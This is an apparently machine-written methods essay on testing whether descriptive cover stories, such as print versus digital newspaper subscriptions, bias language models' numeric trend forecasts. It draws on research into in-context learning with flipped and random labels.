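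Five or ten pairs of stories from unrelated fields would show whether an effect comes from cover stories in general or from one topic. With only one pair, an effect might arise because the model was trained on an unusual amount of text about newspapers, or because it associates "digital" with explosive growth. The pairs should include some quantities that nobody tries to control and some for which a rise is bad news, to separate expectations about direction from optimism.

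### Checking the expectation without data

A story may not create the expectation its writer intended. In a 1983 study by Keren, described by Harvey and Reimers, Canadians and Israelis forecast food prices from four years of exponentially rising figures. Both groups forecast too little growth, but the Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, underestimated it much less. "Food prices" evidently meant different things to the two groups. It may also mean different things to two language models, so the check needs to be repeated for every model in the test.

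This test follows the pattern of the question about a typical pharaoh's reign. In a new conversation, the tester gives the model a story and a starting level but no series. For instance, the prompt could give 100 thousand print subscribers at step 1 and ask for the values at steps 2 to 6. The starting level sets the scale without suggesting a direction. The median change per step over perhaps 50 repetitions estimates m, the slope the story suggests. If a model predicts that print subscriptions will rise, the story isn't contrary for that model, and the tester should replace it. Otherwise, the model would appear to resist the story's influence when the story and the series suggested the same direction.

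The neutral and irrelevant stories should give similar results. These need not be flat, since a model may expect an unnamed quantity to rise. The contrary story should lead to a clear fall, and the supporting story should lead to a rise at least as steep as the neutral story's. The request should use the same wording as the main test, since the wording changed the weights in the coin-toss experiments.

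### How the comparison can go wrong

The numbers have to be plausible under every story. A person's weight is unlikely to go from 88 to 111 kg in ten weeks, so a model may treat the data as an error. The percentage of households with internet access cannot exceed 100. Either story would change the forecast because the numbers don't suit the domain, even if the story implied nothing about the trend's direction. The tester should check the whole range, including the reflected series and the furthest forecasts. Rescaling the numbers can help, but it changes their digits and therefore their tokens, so all four stories should use the same rescaled series.

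Units and dates can identify a domain that the story leaves out. Values between 36.4 and 39.1 look like body temperatures even if the prompt calls them a quantity, and "kg" rules out most economic series. A date can reverse the expected trend, since print newspapers had very different prospects in 1955 and 2015. Using numbered steps instead of dates avoids that problem. If one story needs a unit, such as thousands, the others should have it too.

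A model given a real series, such as "US population by decade", may recall the next census figure instead of extrapolating. The description would then improve the forecast greatly, but only by helping the model recall the answer. A model may also have memorized simple synthetic series such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, which appears all over the internet. Adding random noise and using unremarkable starting values makes this unlikely. A tester who must use real data can choose observations from after the model's training ended, and can check whether the model knows the figures by asking it to continue the series from the title alone.

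**Length and tone.** Stories often differ in more than the fact they are meant to convey. Harvey and Reimers told the profit group that they were advising "a successful company" whose results would affect its acquisitions policy. The loss group advised "a loss-making company" that might be put up for sale. Some of the 2.46-pixel gap may come from the gloomier setting rather than the words "profit" and "loss". It is safest to use stories of equal length that differ by only a word or two. Where that is impossible, testing several paraphrases of each story will show how much the phrasing matters.

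**Claims about the future.** The possible sale of the loss-making company also hints at what may happen next, and a forecaster could reasonably act on it. Words such as "growing", "struggling" and "soon" can have the same effect, as can mentioning a planned event. For example, adding "declining" before "print edition" would turn the label into a claim.

The story can come before or after the numbers. In the usual kind of language model, the internal representation of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a story that comes first can affect how the model represents every number. A story that comes last can't change those representations, but it can still affect the forecast. Users write prompts both ways, so neither order is the correct one. For each of the four stories, the tester should put the story first in half of the prompts and last in the other half, and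 report the results for the two orders separately.

**A neutral story can still suggest a domain.** "Reading" suggests an instrument, "score" a test or a game, and "output" a factory. To check for this, the tester can show the model the neutral prompt with its numbers and ask what the quantity probably is. If the answers keep naming the same domain, the wording, the numbers or both are suggesting it. Varied guesses are a better sign, although a model that names a domain when asked may not use one when forecasting.

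In an earlier study, Glaser and colleagues asked people to forecast investments from either prices or returns, and attributed the differences between the forecasts to those descriptions. But the prices appeared as line graphs and the returns as bar graphs, and Tumen and Boduroglu point out that the type of graph could explain at least part of the result. In their own experiment, which had no story, people who saw bar graphs kept their forecasts closer to the average of the series. A prompt would repeat the mistake if it listed sales in a table and the unnamed quantity in a sentence, or gave one of them an extra decimal place.

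Earlier series can also influence later forecasts. Harvey and Reimers gave two groups the same two straight lines, mixed with shallower lines for one group and steeper lines for the other. The group that saw the steeper lines forecast a steeper continuation of the two shared lines. A language model that answers several questions in one conversation also has the earlier series in its prompt, so each forecast needs a new conversation.

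### A complete set for ten points

The following series fits the worked example of a rising trend, with an average of 100, a fitted slope of 2 per step and scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 4:

88, 97, 97, 92, 103, 97, 108, 102, 105, 111

The fitted line continues with 111, 113, 115, 117 and 119 at steps 11 to 15. Each of the four prompts begins with a different sentence:

| Story | Opening sentence | Expected result without data |
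|---|---|---|
| Supporting | The numbers are subscribers to a newspaper's digital edition, in thousands, at steps 1 to 10. | A rise |
| Contrary | The numbers are subscribers to a newspaper's print edition, in thousands, at steps 1 to 10. | A fall |
| Neutral | The numbers are the successive values of a quantity, in thousands, at steps 1 to 10. | No strong direction |
| Irrelevant | The numbers are values copied onto thin yellow paper, in thousands, at steps 1 to 10. | The same as for the neutral story |

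The ten numbers come next, and every prompt ends with the same request: "Forecast the values at steps 11 to 15. Reply with five numbers separated by commas." In the other order, the numbers come before the story.

All four sentences have 16 words. The supporting and contrary ones differ only in the words "digital" and "print". A newspaper wants more subscribers to either edition, so optimism should affect both forecasts similarly. Either edition could rise from 88 to 111 thousand subscribers, or fall by the same amount. The phrase "in thousands" hints that the unnamed quantity is a count, but it appears in every version. The irrelevant detail is deliberately dull, because a more striking one might suggest a domain.

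The supporting story is probably the weakest part of the set. A model may expect digital subscriptions to grow by much more than 2 thousand a step, and the story would then push the forecast for step 15 above 119. The run without data would reveal this. For the print edition, a median fall of 1 thousand a step, with a standard deviation of 1, would match the earlier example, where the best forecast for step 15 was 114.4.

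Reflecting the series gives 112, 103, 103, 108, 97, 103, 92, 98, 95, 89. The same four sentences still work, but the print edition is now the supporting story and the digital edition is the contrary one.

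## Collecting forecasts and measuring the shift

The model answers each newspaper prompt with five values, for steps 11 to 15, in a single reply. This takes fewer requests than collecting each value separately, and it shows whether a story matters more for distant steps. But the model writes the value for step 11 first and may then make the later values fit it. Lei and Cooper gave models two points of an unknown curve and asked for other points, either one at a time or all in one reply. A warning that the two points did not determine the curve changed the predictions considerably when models gave them one at a time, but less when they gave them all in one reply. A cover story might also have less influence when the model gives all five values together, so a tester should also ask for step 15 alone on some of the series.

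### Intervals and repeated answers

A single number for each step shows how far a story moves the forecast, but not whether it makes the model more certain. The spread of repeated answers doesn't show this either. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, when told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, answered A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution in one call, it gave the right percentages. The test used categories rather than forecasts, but a model that answers 118 every time might likewise give 105 a sizeable probability if asked.

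It is better to ask for quantiles, such as the values that the quantity has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The middle value is the point forecast, and the outer two form a 90% interval. Models tend to make these intervals too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, and even the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, captured the true value only 79.1% of the time. A tester can still compare interval widths under two stories, as long as the model is about equally overconfident under both.

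Repeated answers to the same prompt help measure random variation. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with identical prompts at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1-8B did so in about 9%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can also distort the result. Suppose a model answers 118 in 60% of runs and 110 in the rest, and a cover story reduces the share of 118s to 45%. The average forecast falls by 1.2. At temperature zero, where the model always gives its likelier answer, the forecast would fall by 8. If the story instead reduced the share to 55%, the forecast at temperature zero would not change.

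### Sessions, reasoning and tools

Besides using a new conversation for each prompt, the tester should mix the stories in random order, so that if the provider updates the model halfway through, the update affects all the stories alike. Ma and colleagues took both precautions in their controlled tests of variable names.

Models should be tested both with and without reasoning, because a model that first writes out calculations may weigh the data differently, as happened with the coin tosses. In QuantSightBench, Claude Opus 4.5's intervals captured 65% of true values at low reasoning effort and 73% at high effort, but GPT-5.1 did slightly worse at high effort than at medium. Li and colleagues could not switch off the reasoning step in Claude Opus 5.5, so some models can't be tested both ways.

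The main test should run without tools because they change the task. A model that can run code may fit a line and report 119, in which case the story can only affect which method it chooses or whether it adjusts the result. A model with web search may look up real newspaper figures. Even when no tools are requested, a tester who uses a company's servers can't be completely sure that the model used none. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) handles this problem well, reporting that the researchers requested no tools or retrieval in their Gemini calls but could not rule out undocumented behavior on the provider's side.

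The tester also needs a fixed rule for extracting the forecast from each reply. Ma and colleagues used such a rule to extract a single number, and it failed on only 10 of 603,120 predictions in their main experiment. But the extracted number may not be the quantity the tester asked for. In the coin-toss experiments, some models reported the number of heads in the latest batch when asked about the next toss. A forecaster might similarly write 118,000 instead of 118, or repeat the last five observations.

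Researchers should decide before the test which errors to correct, which replies to request again and which to discard. If the forecast for a series is unusable under one story, its forecast under the other story also drops out of the comparison. They should also report the number of failures for each story, because a model may, for example, refuse more often when the numbers describe a patient.

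### Scoring the ten-point example

Suppose a model forecasts 118 for step 15 under the neutral story and 110 under the contrary story about print subscribers. Given the print story without the series, it predicts a fall of 1 thousand a step. The tester turns this slope into a forecast by drawing a line with that slope through the middle of the data. The ten values average 100, and their midpoint is 9.5 steps before step 15, so the story-only forecast is 100 − 9.5 = 90.5.

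The prior weight is the share of the distance from the neutral forecast to the story-only forecast that the model covers:

prior weight = (neutral forecast − story forecast) / (neutral forecast − story-only forecast).

The shift here is (118 − 110)/(118 − 90.5) = 8/27.5 = 0.29. The Bayesian standard allows 0.16, which would put the forecast at about 113.5.

For this comparison to work, the falling line and all the other forecast lines in the ratio must pass through the midpoint of the data, because the Bayesian formula combines slopes and does not change the average level. If the falling line started from the last observation, 111, it would reach 106 at step 15, and the weight would seem to be 8/12, or 0.67.

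Other measures describe the same shift. The table adds three invented values: a forecast of 121 under the supporting story, and 90% interval widths of 20 under the neutral story and 24 under the contrary one.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paired difference from the neutral story | 110 − 118 | −8 |
| Gap between opposite stories | 121 − 110 | 11 |
| Change in implied slope | (110 − 118)/9.5 | −0.84 per step |
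| Change in interval width | 24 − 20 | +4 |
| Prior weight | 8/27.5 | 0.29 |

The basic result is the paired difference, expressed in the units of the series. Measuring the gap between forecasts made with opposite stories doesn't require a truly neutral description, but you can't tell from that gap which story moved the forecast.

The implied slope makes forecasts at different distances comparable. If a story changes only the slope, the shift should grow from 4.6 at step 11 to 8 at step 15. A shift of about 8 at every step would mean the story changed the level, perhaps because the model assigns low probability to a print newspaper having as many as 111 thousand subscribers.

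The interval shows how the model handles the conflict between story and data. In the Bayesian example, which uses normal distributions, adding the contrary story should slightly narrow the 90% interval for step 15, from 19.5 to 18.7, because any story counts as extra information in the formula. A wider interval is also reasonable if the conflict makes the forecaster doubt both sources, but an interval half as wide would suggest overconfidence.

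If the test includes reflected series, a contrary story should push some forecasts down (for rising series) and others up (for falling ones). Shifts of −8 and +8 have a plain average of zero, which hides the effect, so the tester should count a shift as positive when it goes in the direction the story suggests. The plain average is still worth reporting because it shows when a story raises every forecast.

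### Why the fitted line is the wrong baseline

The fitted line gives 119 at step 15, only 1 more than the neutral forecast, so the choice of baseline hardly matters in this example. It matters much more for a model that usually flattens trends. If such a model forecasts 112 under the neutral story and 110 under the contrary one, the shift measured from the neutral forecast is 2, and the prior weight is 2/21.5, or 0.09. Measured from the fitted line, the shift would be 9 and the weight 0.32, but most of that shift would be ordinary trend damping rather than an effect of the story.

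The fitted line is still useful for separately measuring how well the model forecasts without a story. A model that forecasts 90 under every story has a shift of zero but is of little use as a forecaster.

### When the ratio breaks down

The prior weight is unreliable when the story-only forecast is close to the neutral one. Suppose a supporting story raises the forecast from 118 to 119, and the story-only forecast is 119.5. The weight is then 0.67. If random variation lowers the story-only forecast to 118.5, the weight becomes 2, and at 117.5 it becomes −2, even though the story raises the forecast by the same amount in all three cases.

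Psychologists have had the same problem in experiments on advice. They divide the change in a person's estimate by the difference between the advice and the first estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that this ratio can be negative or greater than one, and is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* excluded trials in which the first estimate matched the advice, as well as ratios below −1.3 or above 1.3.

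The second exclusion is risky in a test of cover stories because a weight of 1.5 may be a real overreaction. It is safer to set a minimum distance between the neutral and story-only forecasts before looking at the results, and to report only paired differences for series below that minimum.

Researchers should also average the shifts and distances across series before dividing. Suppose the shifts in three series are 8, 7 and 1, and the distances are 27, 25 and 0.5. Dividing within each series gives weights of 0.30, 0.28 and 2, which average 0.86. Dividing the total shift by the total distance gives 16/52.5, or 0.30, which describes the three series much better.

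Different kinds of behavior can also produce the same average weight. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, people typically give advice a mean weight of 0.3, but Soll and Larrick observed that they need not be compromising on each estimate. A model with an average weight of 0.29 might move 29% of the way toward the story in every series, or it might ignore the story in 71% of series and adopt it completely in the rest. A histogram of the weights would distinguish the two.

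### Finding the expectation behind the story

The denominator requires a forecast based on the story alone. Ma and colleagues did not have to ask for one because a known physical formula determined what the names implied. No formula predicts the future of a newspaper's print edition, so a tester has to get that forecast from the model.

The simplest way to estimate the slope a cover story suggests is to ask the model. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) asked models for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient in a linear equation, such as one predicting a disease from a patient's measurements. They repeated the question with 100 rephrased descriptions of the task and combined the answers into one distribution. For a cover story, the coefficient would be the change per step. The mean would estimate m, the suggested slope, and the standard deviation would estimate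 t, the uncertainty about that slope.

However, a model may not use the expectation it states. To test this, Capstick and colleagues described a task to GPT-3.5-turbo, gave it 25 random sets of inputs but no worked examples, and asked it to predict the outcomes as a linear model would. They then fitted a linear equation to its predictions. They repeated this five times for each description to get a distribution of the coefficients the model actually used.

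They compared this distribution with the stated one using the energy statistic, which runs from 0 for identical distributions up to 1. The statistic ranged from 0.15 for a thyroid dataset to 0.39 for one on urinary tract infections. The coefficients in use were often close to zero, so the model seemed to apply less knowledge than the stated distribution contained.

GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and the task concerned medical predictors, not trends. But the result shows how direct questions could distort the prior weight. If a model states a slope of −1 but uses −0.2, the story-only forecast should be 98.1, not 90.5. The weight in the example would then be 8/19.9, or 0.40, instead of 0.29. Calculating the slope from forecasts requested in the same words as the main test reduces this risk.

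Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used an indirect method that never asks for the expectation itself. To find GPT-4's expectations about how long men live, they proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a starting age.
2. Tell the model that a man is this age and ask how long he will live.
3. Pick a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan.
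4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new age, for 12 predictions in all.
5. Run 100 such chains and collect the last prediction from each.

The method assumes that each prediction is a random draw from the model's posterior distribution, which is proportional to p(age | lifespan) × p(lifespan). Each new age is a draw from p(age | lifespan). Alternating between the two draws is Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical technique that gradually removes the influence of the starting age. The final predictions are then draws from the model's prior, p(lifespan). Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the chains settled after 2 rounds for lifespans, 8 for the reigns of pharaohs and 11 for film box-office takings.

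To test a cover story, the tester could generate five noisy points with a slope of +4, label them as print subscribers and ask for a forecast. The tester would then use the slope implied by the forecast to generate the next five points. With five points, the Bayesian prior weight is 0.62, so each round should remove 62% of the remaining distance to the story's slope of −1. After five rounds, the average slope would be −0.96. With ten points per round, the average slope would still be about +1 after five rounds, so short series work better.

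*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that the method can produce a false prior. Zhu and Griffiths had also applied it to coin flips, where GPT-4's chains ended mostly near 0% or 100% heads, as if it expected coins to be completely biased. But a model with no such belief could produce the same result by repeating the proportion it sees. If it sees 7 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 70 in 100. The next ten flips, simulated at that rate, might contain 8 heads, and the count keeps changing at random until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays.

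In such a case the starting value affects where the chains end, so Cui and Yu varied it. GPT-4o mini's results depended on the starting value, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's centered on 50% heads wherever the chains began. On life expectancy, every model they tested settled on a similar distribution from different starting ages.

A model can pass this check and still make t look too small. In the trend version, a model that always gives its best estimate instead of a random draw would still settle around the correct slope of −1, but its slopes would have a standard deviation of about 0.53 when the true t is 1. Using 0.53 for t raises the Bayesian weight for ten points from 0.16 to 0.41, so the model's 0.29 would no longer look like bias. Overconfident stated intervals also lead to an underestimate of t. A tester should report how the verdict changes with t. In the example, 0.29 is too high if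 t is 1 but almost exactly right if t is 0.7.

The iterated method also requires many calls, 1,200 per story for 100 chains of 12 predictions. Direct forecasts from the story are enough for most of the test, and the iterated method can serve as a check on a few stories.

### Analyzing the results

The series is the unit of analysis because answers about the same series share its noise. Ten answers about each of 200 series therefore provide 200 independent observations, not 2,000. The tester should average the repeated answers for each series or use clustered standard errors, which allow for related observations. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage. A conclusion about cover stories in general should also allow for differences between the pairs of stories. Otherwise, 1,000 forecasts about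 newspapers would be mistaken for evidence about every topic.

A paired test uses the difference between the two forecasts for each series. Suppose the forecasts under each story have a standard deviation of 20 across series, and the forecasts under the two stories have a correlation of 0.875. The differences then have a variance of 20² + 20² − 2 × 0.875 × 20 × 20 = 100, so their standard deviation is 10. If each story had separate series, the variance would be 20² + 20² = 800, and the test would need eight times as many series per story for the same precision.

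To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 2 at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 2² = 196 series.

Detecting a shift of 1 takes four times as many series as detecting a shift of 2. There are 48 combinations of direction, shape, noise and length, with 20 series each, or 960 in all. Together, the 960 series are enough to detect an average shift of about 0.9, but the 20 series in a single combination can detect only shifts of about 6.3 or more. The standard deviation of 10 is an assumption and should be replaced with an estimate from a small pilot.

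Repeating each prompt reduces the number of series needed, but not the total number of calls. Suppose the variance is 100, of which 64 comes from random variation in the answers. Asking four times reduces this part to 16 and the total to 52, so 102 series are enough. With two stories, this takes 816 calls, compared with 392 for asking once about each of 196 series. Since new series are easy to generate, it is usually better to add series than repetitions.

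The most informative result is a curve of prior weight against the number of data points. Ma, Wang and Fountas varied the conditions of their perception tasks for a similar reason, since a pull towards the prior was not enough to show Bayesian behavior. The following curves are invented, but they show what three kinds of model might produce if the slope, the noise and the story stay the same:

| Points | Bayesian weight | Model that ignores the story | Model that uses it sensibly | Biased model |
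|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The sensible and biased models are almost indistinguishable with five points, so a test that uses only short series could easily miss the bias. The comparison also assumes that the trend will last. Adding the same sentence, such as "The underlying trend does not change", to every prompt makes that assumption explicit.

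### What the patterns mean

A difference that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the cover story has no effect, because the test may have been too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. With 196 series and a standard deviation of 10, the 90% confidence interval extends about 1.2 on either side of the average shift. If the limit is 2, the average shift must be smaller than about 0.8 for the whole interval to fall within the limit.

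The same method includes comparisons with a known answer. For cover stories, two runs of the neutral prompt should show no difference, and adding "Subscriptions will fall by 1 thousand at every step from now on" should clearly lower the forecasts. The story-only forecasts must also differ from the neutral ones, because otherwise the model may have had no expectation to apply.

If a model uses the cover story sensibly, its prior weight stays close to the Bayesian one, falls as the series gets longer and rises when the data are noisier. The irrelevant story has little effect.

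A shift counts as bias if the weight exceeds the Bayesian weight across many series and over a plausible range of t, or if it stays high as a stable trend continues. A single weight of 0.29 from ten points is weak evidence of bias, since uncertainty about the noise could by itself justify a weight as high as 0.42.

The tester can test for bias more directly, without estimating t, by choosing "digital" or "print" at random for each series and saying in the prompt that the choice was random. The correct prior weight is then zero at every length, so any consistent difference between the two sets of forecasts is bias.

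## Evidence from classification: examples that contradict the meaning of their labels

Much of the evidence on whether language models rely on data or on the meaning of words comes from classification, where a model sorts texts into categories. A prompt might show several movie reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and end with a new review for the model to label. Normally, the examples and the meaning of the labels lead to the same answer. Swapping the labels, so that "Amazing film!" is "negative" and "Waste of time" is "positive", makes them lead to opposite answers. A model that then labels a glowing new review "negative" is following the examples, while one that labels it "positive" is relying on the usual meaning of the words. The examples correspond to the numbers in a trend, and the meaning of the labels corresponds to a cover story that contradicts those numbers.

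### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested a milder change, replacing the correct labels with random ones, usually in prompts with 16 examples. They tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3, in two ways each, on up to 26 datasets. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing which labels are available, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer.

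However, random labels don't contradict the usual meaning, because with two options about half are still correct and there is no opposite rule to learn. The closest equivalent in forecasting is a series of pure noise, where a forecaster has good reason to rely on the story. Labels that were always wrong hurt performance more in one of the models, GPT-J, which lost nearly 10 points in classification.

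Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test with Llama and Falcon models of up to 70 billion parameters. They also measured the probability the models assigned to the correct label. When a model could do the task with correctly labeled examples, random labels almost always lowered that probability, even if accuracy hardly changed. The effect grew with the number of examples and the size of the model. Measuring only accuracy can therefore miss an effect of the labels, just as checking only whether a forecast rises or falls would miss a change in its slope.

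### Flipped labels and model size

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether models follow examples whose labels are wrong. They used three families of OpenAI models (GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex) and two of Google's (PaLM and Flan-PaLM). Six of the seven tasks were suitable for flipping because they had only two labels. These included judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and recognizing duplicate questions. Each prompt normally had 16 examples per label. The researchers flipped a growing share of the examples' labels but scored the models' answers against the true ones. With every label flipped, a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored them would keep its usual score.

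The accuracy of the InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the flipped examples most of the time. Small models' accuracy fell only slightly and often stayed above 50%. The largest GPT-3 model dropped to about chance, which suggests that the examples canceled the labels' usual meaning without replacing it. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so PaLM provides the cleanest comparison across sizes, because its three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) had the same training data. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%.

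A small model might fail this test because it can't learn from examples. To check, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which serve the same purpose as a neutral cover story. Small models lost more accuracy than large ones, so weak learning was part of the problem. But one mid-sized model, text-curie-001, scored up to 74 points higher on sentiment classification with meaningless labels than with flipped ones. It could learn from the examples, but the usual meanings of the flipped labels interfered.

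Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, made models less likely to follow flipped labels. None of the Flan-PaLM models, the instruction-tuned versions of PaLM, scored below guessing even when every label was flipped. Yet Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar". The tuning improved learning from examples but strengthened the semantic prior even more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary labels partly restored the ability to follow flipped ones.

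A smaller experiment by Wei and colleagues comes closest to testing a cover story. They kept "foo" and "bar" as the answers but replaced the words "Input" and "Output" around the examples with descriptions such as "Review" and "Sentiment". The smallest Codex model became less accurate on all three datasets, while the largest hardly changed. Since the descriptions were true and the examples were the same, the smallest model apparently relied on the descriptions at the expense of the examples. The result is only suggestive because the experiment used one model family and 100 test items per dataset.

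Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, found similar effects of size in Llama models and proposed an explanation. They analyzed a very simple network that learns linear regression from examples with several input features. The best small network uses only the directions in which the inputs vary most, while the best large one uses them all, so it picks up more signal but also more noise. If this holds for real models, larger ones would respond more to examples, whether or not the examples are reliable. The argument doesn't transfer directly to a time series, which has only one input, the step number.

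### Whether small models ever learn the flip

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) concludes that small models cannot learn flipped labels. The study tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using one to eight examples. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task.

The rate is zero by definition, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. For a glowing review, the true label is POS and the flipped one is NEG, so no answer can match both. The same is true of the tasks with three or four labels, because the flip replaces every label with a different one. A model would score zero whether it followed the flipped examples perfectly or ignored them, so the rate doesn't show whether models can learn the flip.

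Krishna Kumar also reports accuracy, which is informative. On tasks with two labels, every usable answer that doesn't match the true label must match the flipped one. The table gives the accuracy of two versions of Llama-3.1-8B after eight examples, scored against the true labels:

| Task | Base model, correct examples | Base model, flipped examples | Instruction-tuned, correct examples | Instruction-tuned, flipped examples |
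|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (SST-2) | 91.9% | 37.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Movie reviews (IMDB) | 92.2% | 41.1% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| Hate speech | 75.2% | 34.6% | 66.8% | 53.7% |
| Paraphrases | 71.1% | 54.4% | 64.6% | 44.7% |
| Duplicate questions | 77.3% | 60.1% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

On the SST-2 reviews, the base model followed the flipped labels in 21.5% of its usable answers after one example and 62.6% after eight, so the rate might have kept rising with more examples. The base model followed the flipped labels more often than the instruction-tuned version on four of the five tasks, which agrees with the earlier result for PaLM.

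A low score with flipped examples doesn't by itself show that a model learned the flip. Llama-3.2-3B scored 34.8% on paraphrases with flipped examples, but it scored only 42.9% with correct ones, so it was bad at the task. Model size didn't have a consistent effect in this range. With eight flipped examples of SST-2 reviews, the Gemma models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters scored 66.9%, 81.6% and 63.0%, so the middle one followed the flipped labels least.

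The prompts also contained an instruction that favored the usual meaning of the labels. Even when the examples had flipped labels, the prompts began by telling the model to "classify the sentiment of the following review as POS or NEG". A model that answers POS for a glowing review may be following that instruction, which could explain some of the apparent resistance to the flipped labels. It isn't obvious which answer the user would want.

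Other work also shows that small models can respond to flipped labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested seven models of about 1 billion parameters on flipped versions of 16 datasets. All seven matched the flipped labels more often with examples than without them. The examples moved the models toward the new rule, but this result doesn't show that the models followed it most of the time.

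### How the influence of examples grows

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe learning from examples with a formula. Applied to flipped labels, it is

log(odds of the flipped rule) = log(odds before any examples) + γN<sup>1−α</sup>,

where N is the number of flipped examples, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is how quickly further examples lose value. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and γ is 1. If every example counts equally (α = 0), the two rules become equally likely after about 7 examples. If α is 0.5, it takes about 48. The probability of following the flip follows an S-shaped curve, with little change at first, then a rapid shift and finally a plateau.

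Bigelow and colleagues tested this on financial news sentences with rotated "positive", "neutral" and "negative" labels. The model learned the new labels but needed many more examples than in their other tasks. The fitted formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behavior on data left out of the fitting.

Under this formula, enough examples overcome any prior. But when Kossen and colleagues filled the prompt with as many flipped examples as it could hold, the models' confidence leveled off below what it was with correct labels, although they predicted the flipped labels better than guessing would. The researchers concluded that the labels' usual meaning has a permanent effect. Very slow learning remains possible, however, because the prompts couldn't be made longer. Telling the models about the flip helped at first but made no difference once there were many examples.

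Kossen and colleagues also changed the labeling rule partway through the prompt. After equal numbers of examples with correct and flipped labels, the models favored whichever labeling had come last. An ideal learner with no reason to think the rule had changed would have weighted both equally.

A model may also follow examples without learning a rule from them. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was 0% to 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had a balanced mix of labels. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu interprets this as retrieval from the labels in the prompt. Such copying can't explain success with flipped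 labels, because both labels appear in the prompt and the model has to choose the right one. But a forecaster that copied recent numbers would seem unaffected by a cover story even if it hadn't detected the trend.

### What carries over to trends

These experiments show that a label's meaning can compete with the examples, and that the relative influence of each depends on the model and the number of examples. They don't measure how much a cover story would affect a forecast. In classification, the meaningful word is the answer itself, so a model that follows the contradictory examples has to write "negative" after praise. A forecasting model writes digits, and the words "print edition" can affect them only through the model's expectations about how subscriptions change.

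A flipped label is also an outright contradiction, whereas rising print circulation is only surprising, because some newspapers do gain print readers. In the ten-point series used earlier, three of the nine steps go down, which fits the contrary story. The story and the data can both be partly right, and the best forecast often lies between them. With two labels, a model has to output one or the other.

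Evidence also accumulates at different rates across labeled examples and points in a series. Suppose people mislabel 10% of reviews by accident. Each flipped example is nine times as likely under a reversed rule as under the usual one, so five examples favor reversal by about 59,000 to 1. For a series with a fitted slope of +2 and noise with a standard deviation of 4, five points favor a slope of +2 over −1 by only about 17 to 1. Ten points raise this to about 12 billion to 1, which is more than ten flipped examples would provide. Results from prompts with five or ten labeled examples therefore provide little evidence about series with the same number of points.

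The next review in a classification test also comes from the same source as the examples, so the flipped rule should still apply to it. But a trend can end, so a model could take full account of ten steps of rising print subscriptions and still reasonably predict a fall.

### Predictions for numeric trends

The classification results suggest several predictions, which assume a stable trend and a contrary story.

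Prior weight should fall faster in larger models as the series gets longer. With five points, a larger model may give the story as much weight as a smaller one, or more, because it has learned more about newspapers and so few points are weak evidence. The difference should appear at 20 or 40 points. This comparison should include only models that can continue the series under a neutral story.

An instruction-tuned model should give the story more weight than the base model it came from. A test of this needs to give both models the same plain prompt, because the format can affect the result. In Liu's experiments, using the chat format reduced the effect of identical labels in one instruction-tuned Llama model.

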